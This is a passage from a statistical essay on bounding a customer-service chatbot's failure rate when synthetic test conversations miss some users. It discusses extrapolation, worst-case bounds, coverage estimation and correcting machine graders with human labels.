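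For a language with no conversations, the model's estimate is just the average of the other languages, with a range based on how much they vary. If a typical language has a failure rate of 3% and the languages' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% range for a new language is roughly 0.8% to 11%. That range is right only if the missing language resembles a random draw from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the generator and the chatbot are weak in the same languages, the missing language won't resemble such a draw, and the average of the tested languages will understate its failure rate. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) lists older people, people on low incomes and speakers of less-represented languages among the groups that training data tend to cover poorly.

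Whether a model is a reasonable way to fill an empty cell also depends on why the cell is empty. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give an example in which all 15 patients in one category had received a treatment. Perhaps 1% of such patients go untreated, in which case a sample of 15 would include none of them 86% of the time. Or perhaps doctors always treat such patients. The results look the same either way, but only in the first case would a larger sample eventually include untreated patients and show whether the model was right.

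More flexible models still need assumptions. In the same example, Zivich, Cole and Westreich tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that sorts cases into small groups. With at least ten patients in each group, it gave nearly the same answer as a logistic model. When they allowed groups as small as five, it could fit the empty cell too closely and lead to the same division by zero as the raw data.

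### When the model is right, and when it is wrong

Chen and colleagues tested such methods in a simulation where they knew the true values. They built a population of 20,000 people with three characteristics and an outcome, then excluded up to 40% of them from volunteering, starting with the least accessible. Each run drew about 1,000 volunteers from the rest and a reference survey of 500 people from the whole population. The survey recorded people's characteristics but not the outcome. The maker is in a similar position with the shop's order records.

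The analyst's regression always assumed that the outcome rose in a straight line with each characteristic. This was true in one version of the population, but in another the relationship with one characteristic was curved. The table gives the average error over 5,000 runs with 40% of people excluded.

| Method | Straight-line population | Curved population |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by estimated chance of taking part | 0.7% | 8.7% |
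| Predicting outcomes by regression | 0.4% | 10.6% |
| Weighting and regression combined | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Weighting calibrated to population totals | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| Separate estimates for covered and absent people | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| Separate estimates plus a follow-up sample | 0.1% | −1.6% |

So only a correct model can make up for the absence of two fifths of the population. Statisticians call the combined method *doubly robust*, because it works if either the weighting or the regression is right. When everyone could take part, its error in the curved population was only 0.2%, even though the regression was wrong. Once some people had no chance of taking part, the weighting was wrong too, and could no longer correct for the regression.

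For the last row, the analyst measured the outcomes of a follow-up sample of about 40 people from the absent group. This removed most of the systematic error. Because the sample is small, a single survey that used it would still typically be off by about 11%, much like the other methods. Following up more people would shrink this error, whereas recruiting more volunteers would not remove the bias in the other methods.

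The simulation was an easy test in one respect, because absent people differed little from covered people. In the curved population, the average outcome was 3.59 among covered people and 3.42 among absent people. An analyst who measured the covered group perfectly and ignored everyone else would have been 2% off. The method with separate estimates was 7.9% off, which implies that its regression overestimated the absent group's average by about 20%. Assuming that absent people were like covered people would have overestimated it by 5%, so extrapolating produced a larger error than ignoring the absent group would have. Ignoring absent users would matter far more in the earlier shop example, where the chatbot failed them 15 times as often as everyone else.

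Some newer methods don't formally require that everyone could have taken part. Czerniawska, Chlebicki and colleagues (2024), in *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching*, fill in each unknown outcome by copying it from "donors" in the sample whose predicted outcomes are similar. They report that this worked well in simulations of undercoverage, including undercoverage by rule, with one exception. Still, the standard version assumes that a large enough sample would contain donors similar to every person in the population. A Portuguese-speaking customer seeking a refund would need donors who are similar in every way that affects the chatbot's behaviour, and an English-speaking customer with a complicated refund may not be.

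### Choosing what to give up

*Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) compares the main options on a medical problem. A trial in the early 1990s had tested two-drug against one-drug treatment for HIV. Zivich and colleagues wanted to estimate the benefit of two drugs over one among American women with HIV in general, measured in CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The trial included 276 women with starting CD4 counts between 124 and 771. In a broader group of 1,932 women, 20% had counts below that range and 9% above it.

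| Approach | Estimated benefit (CD4 cells per mm³) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the trial result unchanged | 41 | 5 to 77 |
| Narrow the population to the trial's range | 78 | 41 to 115 |
| Leave starting CD4 count out of the analysis | 64 | 18 to 110 |
| Extrapolate with a regression | 51 | −47 to 150 |
| Add outside knowledge | 50 to 94 | 23 to 120 |

Narrowing the population gives a valid answer, but only for the people still included. The maker could do the same by certifying the chatbot for English-speaking customers only. Zivich and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide how to treat the people left out, and the analysis doesn't address that decision. If the shop lets Portuguese speakers use the chatbot anyway, the certificate is accurate but doesn't cover how the chatbot treats them.

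Leaving out the attribute that creates an empty cell removes the cell from the table. A maker who classified conversations by purpose alone, and not by language, would have plenty of refund requests and no empty cells. This assumes that language makes no difference once purpose is known, and the maker would be assuming it only because data on language were missing.

Extrapolation still answers the original question, but only if the fitted trend continues where there are no data. Zivich and colleagues tested this in a simulated trial that admitted only patients with counts up to 300. When the benefit kept rising at the same rate above 300, extrapolation was off by 1%, and its 95% intervals contained the truth 95% of the time. When the benefit levelled off above 300 and fell above 800, extrapolation was off by 22%, and its intervals contained the truth 7% of the time. Within the trial's range,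 the benefit followed a straight line in both cases, so no one could have detected the later change from the trial data.

An analyst with no outside knowledge can at least allow for the possibility that the trend might change. When Zivich and colleagues let the slope change by an unknown amount in either direction, the estimate was just as far off, but the intervals contained the truth 95% of the time and were more than two and a half times as wide. Extrapolating without this allowance treats the trend as certain to continue, which is hard to justify if the analyst thinks too little is known to use outside evidence.

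For the real trial, Zivich and colleagues used outside evidence. Studies of how the drugs act in the body suggested that adding a second drug would do little harm at worst, and small clinical studies suggested how large the benefit might be. The researchers turned these findings into a range for women outside the trial's limits, which is why the last row of the table has a range of estimates. The maker might similarly use the failure record of an older chatbot that served Portuguese speakers. Outside evidence must be relevant as well as available. In the simulations, it removed nearly all the error, but the researchers had generated it from the target population.

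An analyst can also report how much the conclusion depends on the missing group. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, divide the population into people the study could not have included, people it included too rarely, and people it represents well. They estimate results for the well-represented group and vary the assumptions about everyone else. In the shop's table, the three tested cells contribute 2.06 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the overall rate is below 3% only if the chatbot fails in fewer than about 12% of Portuguese refund conversations. A reader who knows the chatbot can judge whether that is plausible. If nobody can judge this, the maker has to assume the worst case.

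### Uruguay's missing tenth

Uruguay's 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population, compared with about 4% in 2011. In Montevideo, the capital, census takers missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) describes how the national statistics institute tried to correct the results.

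It first tried to fill in missing households by copying records from similar households that had answered. This hardly changed the results, because the copied records came from people the census had already reached and so reproduced the same population. Drawing more test cases from the same generator has the same weakness.

The institute then searched government databases for people who had recently dealt with the state but were not in the census. This added about 350,000 people and largely corrected the total. But the databases recorded little beyond sex, age and approximate location, leaving out about a hundred census variables such as education and housing conditions. They were also more likely to omit poor people and informal workers, who have less contact with the state. The shop's order records have the same limitation.

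Finally, the institute weighted the households it had reached. It divided the country into about 4,500 small areas and estimated the share of households the census had reached in each. To do this, it used the households that had answered online. Census takers were supposed to visit these too, so the share they linked to a dwelling indicated how hard an area was to cover. If the census had missed 20% of an area's households, each household it had reached received a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The institute then adjusted the weights again to match the totals for age, sex and region.

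Weighting raised the estimated share of people living in informal settlements from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the rural share from 4.1% to 5.0%. A separate survey of people the census missed supports the direction of both changes, but does not confirm those people's exact housing conditions.

The method could correct thin strata but not empty ones. It assumes that missed households resemble the counted households in their area, so each area must have some counted households. The institute also capped the weights at 2.5 to keep a few households from dominating the results, so any area where the census missed more than 60% of households would stay undercorrected. A separate count had covered people living on the streets. The institute had no information that justified giving them a larger weight, so it counted each of them once. Ferreira and Goyeneche describe the procedure as a way to reduce bias,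 with no guarantee of removing it.

### Generating extra cases for a thin stratum

A generator can borrow information between groups, much as a multilevel regression does. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3S Testing, a method for testing models that make predictions from tabular data, such as patient records. The tester trains a generator on the entire real test set, uses it to generate many records from one small subgroup, and measures the tested model's accuracy on those records. Training several generators and comparing the resulting accuracy estimates gives a rough interval for the model's accuracy on that subgroup.

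Synthetic records can give a better estimate of a model's accuracy on a small group than the real records they came from. Suppose a test set has 2,000 patients, of whom 15 are women over 80 from an ethnic minority. Accuracy measured on those 15 will be very noisy. But the generator can also use the other patients' records to learn how age, blood pressure and survival are related. If those relationships are similar in the small group, the synthetic records can give an estimate that is somewhat biased but much less noisy.

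On small groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex, the synthetic estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points and estimates from the real test data by 20.3. The second figure is surprisingly high, because van Breugel and colleagues compared only groups with at least 100 cases, and chance alone should make an accuracy estimate from 100 cases wrong by about four points or less on average. Something other than small samples probably accounts for part of the difference.

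The accuracy of the estimates also depended heavily on the generator. In a test on five racial groups, the best generator's estimates were within about three points for four groups but 17.6 points off for the fifth, which made up 9% of the data. Two other generators were off by between 16 and 38 points on every group. The researchers could pick the best generator by checking its output against held-out real data, but a tester can't make that check for a group with no real data.

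Van Breugel and colleagues found that the intervals became 10 to 20 points wide when they reduced subgroups to fewer than ten real cases, and they advised collecting more data. With no real cases, even a narrow interval would be weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Its width reflects how much results differ between generators, and generators trained on the same data can give similar results because they all lack data on the same cases.

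One of their experiments came closer to the case of an absent population. They used detailed records of American prostate cancer patients to predict how accurate several models would be on British patients. They gave the generator the British distribution of a few features, such as age, and assumed that the other features were related to these as they were in America. The estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 when they used the American test data unchanged. The assumption failed when the generator had the British distribution of only one feature. Both countries also recorded the same short list of medical features, but no such list can capture everything about how a customer writes.

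A later test on medical images also had mixed results. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated chest scans for ten combinations of age and sex and used them to test a model that detects COVID-19. On two measures of performance, the synthetic scans ranked the ten groups in the same order as a large set of real scans. The synthetic estimates were more accurate than those from a small real test set for groups with very few scans in that set, but less accurate for well-represented groups. The researchers recommend the method for ranking groups, not for measuring how well the model performs on each.

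The generator had trained on about 72% of the pool from which the researchers drew their real scans, an advantage it would lack in an empty stratum. Even so, a separate classifier assigned the synthetic scans to the requested age group only 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Age may be hard to read from a scan, but the result leaves some doubt about whether the "over 80" scans looked like those of people over 80.

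*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, warns that intervals calculated as if generated cases were real are badly miscalibrated, because the usual formulas ignore the generator's own error.

### Is a language model regular enough?

All these methods need some regularity that links tested users to untested ones. In medicine, biology often provides a reason to expect it. For a language model, the reason has to come from how a particular failure arises. Suppose the chatbot issues wrong refunds because its database tool miscounts the days since purchase. The customer's language doesn't affect that calculation, so the failure rate measured in English is probably a good guide to the rate in Portuguese. It is a much weaker guide if the chatbot fails because it misreads hesitant or indirect requests.

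The τ-bench results of Seshadri and colleagues allow a rough check of the regression approach. The agent's failure rate was 50.8% with younger speakers of Standard American English, 59.0% with younger AAVE speakers and 47.9% with older speakers of Standard American English. The logistic calculation used for the shop predicts from these figures a failure rate of 56% for older AAVE speakers, but the observed rate was 66.6%. That group had only 22 people, so chance may explain much of the difference, but underestimating the failure rate is the dangerous kind of error.

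A tester also cannot safely assume that naming a country has the same effect across models and behaviours, because in tests by Ayad and colleagues it raised some scores and lowered others.

Safety behaviour may be harder to extrapolate across languages than ordinary competence. A model that barely understands a language can't give much dangerous help in it, and a fluent model may recognise a dangerous request and refuse. Harmful answers could be most common in between, where the model understands a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to recognise that it should refuse. The rate of harmful answers would then rise and later fall as training data became scarcer, and a trend fitted to well-resourced languages would miss the rise, much as the simulated HIV trial missed the bend. This is a conjecture, and neither of these two studies shows whether refusals carry over to a language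 like Bemba or Tagalog.

A maker with results in a dozen languages can at least test the extrapolation before relying on it. The maker hides the results for one language, predicts them from the other eleven, compares the prediction with the real result, and repeats this for each language. If the predictions are often wrong by a factor of three, there is no reason to expect a prediction for a thirteenth language to be more accurate. If they are accurate, the maker has some evidence that results follow a pattern across languages, but only across those for which it could find testers and write test cases. A language that is missing because the generator writes it badly is likely to differ more from those twelve than they differ from each other.

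## Bounding the failure rate when some users are untested

A maker who can't justify extrapolating from tested to untested users can still put an upper limit on the overall failure rate. The maker assumes the worst about the untested users, or the worst that seems possible, and combines this with the test result for everyone else. The limit is valid however the chatbot treats the untested users, but it is too high to be useful unless there are few of them.

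### The worst-case bound

Let c be the *covered share*, the fraction of the target population that the test set represents. Let e be the upper limit on the failure rate among covered users, and b the highest failure rate that seems possible among the rest. Every user is either covered or not, so

overall failure rate = c × (rate among covered users) + (1 − c) × (rate among the rest).

Replacing each rate with its limit gives

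overall failure rate ≤ c × e + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose the test set represents 99% of the shop's users, and a clean run has set e at 0.1%. If b is 100%, the limit is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of users nobody tested. If the maker can justify a b of 5%, the limit falls to about 0.15%.

Suppose the shop wants a limit of 1 in 10,000, and nobody can justify setting b below 100%. Then the uncovered share must be below 1 in 10,000, even if the chatbot never fails a covered user.

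*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) works out this kind of bound for samples in which some people's outcomes are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that without any assumption about the missing outcomes, the range of possible values is exactly as wide as the missing share. In the earlier example, stratum C made up 10% of users and the failure rate among the others was 1.33%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 11.2%. The true rate of 3.2% lies inside this range, and testing more users from A and B would not narrow it. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when the data and assumptions restrict it to a range but not to a single value.

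Some statisticians have thought such ranges too wide to bother with. Manski reports that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but that Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should accept that their data can't support a stronger conclusion. His argument is more persuasive for a certificate than for an opinion poll, because a shop deciding whether to use a chatbot needs a reliable upper limit on the failure rate more than a best guess.

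### Choosing a limit for untested users

The maker could get a single figure by assuming that untested users have the same failure rate as tested ones. Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Setting b at 5% falls between assuming nothing about untested users and assuming that they fail at the same rate as tested ones.

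The test data can't show whether 5% is the right value for b. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, points out that data cannot refute an assumption that concerns only the missing outcomes. The shop's chatbot fails in a fifth of its Portuguese conversations, which are 5% of the total, so its true failure rate is at least 1%. With b at 5%, however, the bound would be about 0.35%.

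The best reason for a low b is a restriction that applies to every user. If the chatbot has no access to other customers' records, it can't read out their addresses in any language, so b is zero for that failure. No comparable safeguard prevents it from promising a refund that the shop's policy forbids, because it can make that promise in any conversation.

An assumption that links groups can also narrow the range. In an example of Manski's, data on three doctors' patients put the survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first doctor's patients, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second's, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the only values in all three ranges. Unlike an assumption about b, this one could be refuted by the data, because the ranges might have no value in common.

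The maker might try the same with weekday and weekend customers. If the test covers 99% of weekday users and 90% of weekend users, the bounds with b at 100% are about 1.1% and 10.1%. Assuming equal failure rates would lower the weekend bound to 1.1%, but there is reason to doubt that assumption, because coverage would differ only if different kinds of customers wrote at weekends.

### A guarantee for a stated pattern of use

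The limit e needs care too, because it depends on the mix of covered users. Software engineers have long dealt with this problem through the operational profile, or pattern of use. A test result holds only for a particular profile, which Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), calls one of the main problems of reliability testing. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, for example, engineers tested the computer-based protection system on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

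Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what a clean test can support when the tests have a different mix of demands from real use. Suppose testers run nᵢ tests of demand class i, which makes up a share pᵢ of real use and has an unknown failure rate qᵢ. At 95% confidence, a clean run is compatible with any set of failure rates for which

q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … ≤ 3 (approximately).

The overall failure rate is q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …, and the limit is the largest value it can take under the first condition. A class with few tests can have a high failure rate while using little of the allowance of 3. In the worst case, failures therefore occur first in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. If that class's failure rate reaches 100%, any remaining allowance goes to the class with the next fewest tests relative to its share, and so on.

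In the worst case, a class with no tests has a failure rate of 100%, which uses none of the allowance. Its entire share of use is added to the limit, and the full allowance remains for the tested classes. If the tests have the right mix of those classes, the result is the bound above with b at 100%.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 failure-free tests cover five classes, but only six of the tests are from the rarest class. If real use has the same mix, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of that class in advance would keep the bound to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests of every class would keep it at 0.1% if any class's share grew by up to ten percentage points.

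This remedy suits generators because 300 more conversations of a kind they can already write cost very little. A maker who is unsure how many customers will ask for refunds can generate extra refund requests. But the remedy doesn't help with customers the generator can't imitate.

Developers have also tried to estimate rare failures without testing for each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would draw a harmful answer, then extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities would grow with the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Such a forecast could help a developer judge how a model will behave at scale, but it doesn't reduce the uncovered share. The method assumes that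 test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and in the misuse experiments the same model wrote both. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test could partly correct a mismatch between the two, but not a mismatch that arises as use changes over time.

### Measuring the covered share

The bound is only as reliable as the maker's value for c. To estimate c, the shop can draw real conversations at random from its logs and use a program to search the synthetic set for a close match to each. The proportion without a match estimates 1 − c.

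Suppose 12 of 1,000 real conversations have no match. The estimated uncovered share is 1.2%, and its 95% upper limit is about 1.9%. With e at 0.1% and b at 100%, the overall limit is about 2.0%. If all 1,000 had matches, the upper limit on the uncovered share would be 0.3% by the 3/n rule.

Each of the two limits, for e and for the uncovered share, has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. A maker who wants 95% confidence in the overall limit can calculate each of the two at 97.5% confidence, which changes 3/n to about 3.7/n.

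The logs must also represent the target population, which they can't do if the shop is about to open in a new country.

### What counts as a close match?

Zhang describes a matching rule that Kim and Rao proposed for volunteer surveys. An analyst takes a properly drawn reference sample and, for each person in it, finds the volunteer with the most similar recorded attributes, called the *nearest neighbour*. A person counts as uncovered if their nearest neighbour differs from them by more than a set tolerance. Chen and colleagues call the idea promising but say the tolerance is hard to choose in practice.

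For conversations, the maker must choose both a tolerance and a way to measure distance. A common measure compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings that mainly reflect topic would put "parcel where" close to a polite paragraph about a late delivery, so terse customers would count as covered even if the generator had never written a terse message. Embeddings that mainly reflect style could match a terse refund request with a terse complaint about a parcel.

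Whichever distance measure is used, the choice of tolerance can make anywhere from almost none to all of the real conversations count as covered. The maker could use the typical distance between two real conversations as a benchmark, much as the respondent coverage gap does for survey answers. This would show whether synthetic conversations are as close to real ones as real ones are to each other, but not whether the chatbot treats conversations that are close together alike.

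According to Zhang, this kind of matching requires people's expected outcomes to become more similar as their attributes do. Chatbots can easily break this condition. A customer who bought a coat 29 days ago and one who bought it 31 days ago may write nearly identical messages. If the shop accepts returns only within 30 days, a chatbot that approves both returns will be right only about the first.

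Distances between texts can also mislead when each text is represented by hundreds of numbers. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, constructs a case in which nearly all points lie on the surface of a sphere with very many dimensions. Points drawn from the surface are almost all too far apart to match one another, but a single point at the centre is close enough to match all of them. Similarly, one bland synthetic conversation near the average of everything customers write could match every real conversation. Generators tend to produce people close to the average, so the maker should check how many real conversations depend on the same few matches.

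Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs no tolerance. They treat each person in the sample as a point and draw the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. A person in the reference sample counts as covered if they lie inside the hull, which means some weighted average of people in the sample has exactly their attributes.

Suppose the test has three simulated customers: a 20-year-old who orders once a year, a 60-year-old who orders once a year, and a 20-year-old who orders 30 times a year. Their hull is a triangle. A real 60-year-old who orders 30 times a year falls outside it, although both values are within the tested ranges. Checking the hull reveals this missing combination, which checking each attribute separately would miss.

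A 40-year-old who orders ten times a year is inside the triangle and counts as covered, even though no simulated customer resembles them. This may be reasonable for attributes such as age, but being halfway between two tested customers means little for language or purpose. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the method classified more than 97% of people correctly, but there were only three attributes and a simple cut-off between covered and excluded people that a hull can fit well. A text embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so almost every new conversation would fall outside the hull of any test set of practical size.

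### Estimating the share of unseen types

A maker who wrote the synthetic set from the shop's logs can't use the same logs to check the set's coverage, because every logged conversation would match the case based on it. The maker could ask for fresh logs or use the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing's team devised while breaking the German Enigma code.

The maker sorts n logged conversations into types and counts the types that appear exactly once, f₁. The estimated probability that the next conversation belongs to a type not yet seen is

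unseen share ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose the maker sorts 1,000 conversations by language, purpose and product, and 40 of the resulting types appear only once. The estimated unseen share is 40/1,000, or 4%. A generator instructed to write cases for every type in the logs would therefore miss about 4% of future conversations.

We can see why this works by setting aside one of the 1,000 conversations and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. The type will be missing if it appeared only once in the full set. Repeating this for each conversation gives 40 new types in 1,000 tries. Maurer extends this reasoning to distances, using as the estimate the share of conversations with no other conversation within a set distance. This avoids sorting conversations into types, but brings back the problem of choosing a tolerance.

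The estimate is too imprecise to certify a very small unseen share. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for its error that holds for any population. At 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n).

For 1,000 conversations this is about 16 percentage points, and for 30,000 it is still 2.9. Typical errors are smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the average squared error with n conversations is about 0.61/n for the least favourable population, which implies a typical error of 2.5 points with 1,000 conversations and 0.45 points with 30,000. If the unseen share is 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.45 points is 45 times as large as the share itself.

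If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though unseen types may remain. One of Maurer's results gives an upper limit. If the maker goes through the logs in order and none of the last m conversations is of a new type, the unseen share is below about 8.6/m at 95% confidence. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take 86,000 conversations, while checking a finished synthetic set against fresh logs takes only 30,000 for the same limit. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can estimate the unseen share to within a small proportional error for every population, however large the sample.

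The answer also depends on how finely the maker defines types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimate the share of real use that falls in types with too few examples. They first sorted movement data from wearable sensors into 14 activities, then split each activity by sensor tilt and movement intensity to get 78 types. The share in types with too few examples rose, although the data had not changed. When they defined types even more finely on another set of sensor data, about 95% of use fell in types with fewer than five examples.

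Pal and colleagues found the same 95% when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis, and they see this as evidence of a general pattern. It is weak evidence, because they chose how finely to divide the data in both cases. They also calculated these shares from observed frequencies, so types that never appeared count as 0% of real use. Their results do show that a coverage figure means little without the definition of a type. If "refund request in English" is a single type, the maker can report high coverage, but only by assuming that the chatbot treats a lawyer and a confused teenager alike.

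### The cost of proving coverage

To certify a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000 when b is 100%, the maker must show that the uncovered share is below 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 30,000 randomly drawn real conversations, all of which have a match in the synthetic set.

The maker could instead test the chatbot directly on 30,000 randomly drawn real conversations. If graders found no failures, the same rule would put the failure rate itself below 1 in 10,000. The direct test needs no synthetic set, no definition of a match and no value for b.

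Matching takes more data than this, because failures among covered users also count towards the limit. If the maker allows half the limit for covered users and half for the rest, e and the uncovered share must each be below 1 in 20,000. At 97.5% confidence for each, the maker needs about 74,000 real conversations with matches and another 74,000 clean synthetic conversations. If the maker assumes b is 5%, the uncovered share could be as high as 1 in 1,000, and about 3,700 real conversations would be enough, some 70,000 fewer than without the assumption.

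A defender of synthetic tests can reply that matching real conversations takes much less time than grading them. Grading 30,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, while a program could match them overnight. The shop could run the program itself and give the maker only the number of unmatched conversations, so that no customer's messages left its computers.

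One check of the synthetic set's coverage can also serve several models. To test five chatbots directly on 30,000 real conversations each, the maker would have to grade 150,000 conversations.

These savings are smaller than they first appear, because someone still has to grade the synthetic conversations for every model, and there may be more of them than in a direct test. The maker saves a great deal only if a program can do this grading too. This is sometimes possible because the maker controls the facts in a synthetic conversation. For example, the maker can plant an invented customer's address in the database and search the transcripts for it. It would be much harder to automate judging whether the chatbot had misled someone about a refund.

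Reusing the check has limits too. A simulated customer's later messages depend on what the chatbot says, so only the parts fixed in advance, such as the opening message, stay the same from one model to the next. The shop also has to repeat the check when its customers change.

### What a match must guarantee

The reply also depends on the chatbot failing no more often in matched real conversations than in their synthetic counterparts. In the τ-bench experiments, the agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, even though the simulators and people worked from the same briefs. A program that matched these conversations by task would still have reported a covered share of 100%.

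The maker can allow for such a difference by adding a term to the bound. Let e now be the limit from the synthetic test, and let g be the most by which the failure rate in matched real conversations could exceed the rate in the synthetic ones. Then

overall failure rate ≤ c × (e + g) + (1 − c) × b.

With c at 99%, e at 0.1% and b at 5%, the limit was about 0.15%. If g is just one percentage point, the limit rises to about 1.1%, the same as when the maker assumed the chatbot failed every untested user.

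Stricter matching should reduce g, but it also leaves more real conversations without a match. A maker who accepted only identical opening messages might have a small g but would cover hardly any users. Counting matches can't show how strict the matching should be, because it doesn't measure how the chatbot handles the real conversations. To estimate g, someone has to grade a sample of them.

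## Correcting synthetic results with labelled real data

The maker can use human grades on real conversations to correct the results of a synthetic test, as well as to estimate g. The method depends on which part of the test a machine produced. In some tests called synthetic, a model grades conversations that real customers had, and it may grade them wrongly. In others, a model writes the conversations, which may differ from those real customers have.

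### Correcting a machine grader

Developers use machine grading, called *autoevaluation* or AutoEval, because people can't read every conversation. Suppose a judge model grades all 50,000 chatbot conversations in the shop's logs and flags 6.0% as failures. Reviewers then grade 1,000 of the 50,000, chosen at random.

| | Judge: failure | Judge: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: failure | 32 | 8 | 40 |
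| Reviewers: no failure | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sets of grades. Let f be the judge's grade for a conversation and y the reviewers' grade, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate = average of f over all conversations + average of (y − f) over the labelled ones.

The first average is 6.0%. In the labelled sample, the reviewers found 40 failures and the judge flagged 62, so the judge overstated the failure rate by 2.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6.0% gives an estimate of 3.8%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because a random sample gives an unbiased measure of the judge's errors.

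Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that this is the same method as the difference estimator in survey sampling. For example, a survey might estimate this year's harvest from last year's records, which cover every farm, and then correct the estimate with this year's harvest from a few randomly chosen farms.

Adding the judge's grades makes the estimate more precise, but a mediocre judge helps little. The reviewers' grades alone give a failure rate of 4.0%, with a standard error of 0.62 points. Adding the judge lowers the standard error only to 0.61, because the judge made 38 mistakes in a sample with 40 failures. A tuned version of the method improves on this by multiplying the judge's grades by a factor estimated from the labelled sample. The best factor here is about 0.5, which cuts the standard error to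 0.48 points, the same as if reviewers had graded 1,640 conversations without a judge.

Tuning also protects against a poor predictor. Kawano and colleagues estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, using older models' results as predictions. The typical error was 8.2 points with no predictions. When the predictions came from a single weak model, the error was 10.6 points without tuning and 8.0 with it.

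None of this lowers the number of human grades needed to certify a very small failure rate. Suppose the judge flags nothing in the logs and the reviewers find nothing in their 1,000 conversations. The measured error and its standard error are both zero, but by the 3/n rule the judge could still be missing failures in up to 0.3% of conversations. Certifying a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 human grades, as many as without a judge.

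### Conversations that reviewers cannot grade

The correction measures the judge's errors only in conversations that reviewers might have graded. Suppose 5% of the logged conversations are in Portuguese, and the chatbot fails in 20% of these but the judge flags failures in only 2% of them. If the reviewers grade only English conversations, and the judge's errors in English average out to zero, the correction is zero. The overall estimate is then too low by 5% of 18 points, or 0.9 points. This is the undercoverage formula again, with the judge's errors in place of the chatbot's failures. The proof that the estimator is unbiased requires every case to have a nonzero chance of getting a human label. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) sets out the proof step by step.

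A correction that is right overall can make the results for a particular group worse. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a survey study in which correcting the population average reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. Correcting each group separately could fix this, but it requires labelled data for every group.

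Kawano and colleagues reduce that burden by using labels from other groups to improve the estimates for groups with few labels, much as a multilevel regression does. With a good predictor, this cut the typical error on the 34 task types from 7.4 points to 5.9. The same model can also produce an estimate for a group with no labels, but Kawano and colleagues leave open when such an estimate should be trusted.

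The method fails for a different reason when the conversations are machine-written. If the judge flags 1.0% of the generated conversations and the maker adds the error of −2.2 points measured on real ones, the estimated failure rate is −1.2%, which is impossible. The method works because the judge's average over the labelled sample estimates its average over all the conversations it was drawn from, so the two cancel and leave the reviewers' grades. The labelled sample doesn't estimate the judge's average over generated conversations, so those two averages need not cancel. Tigre and Souto make the same objection to published uses of the method on synthetic surveys, which assume that the synthetic and real populations have the same mix of people.

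### What happens when the labels are a biased sample

Few companies grade a random sample of their traffic. A conversation more often reaches a human grader because the customer complained or a filter flagged it. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of this selection using PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 participants rated their satisfaction with 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants also chose which response to continue the conversation with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7, and the rest averaged 54.1.

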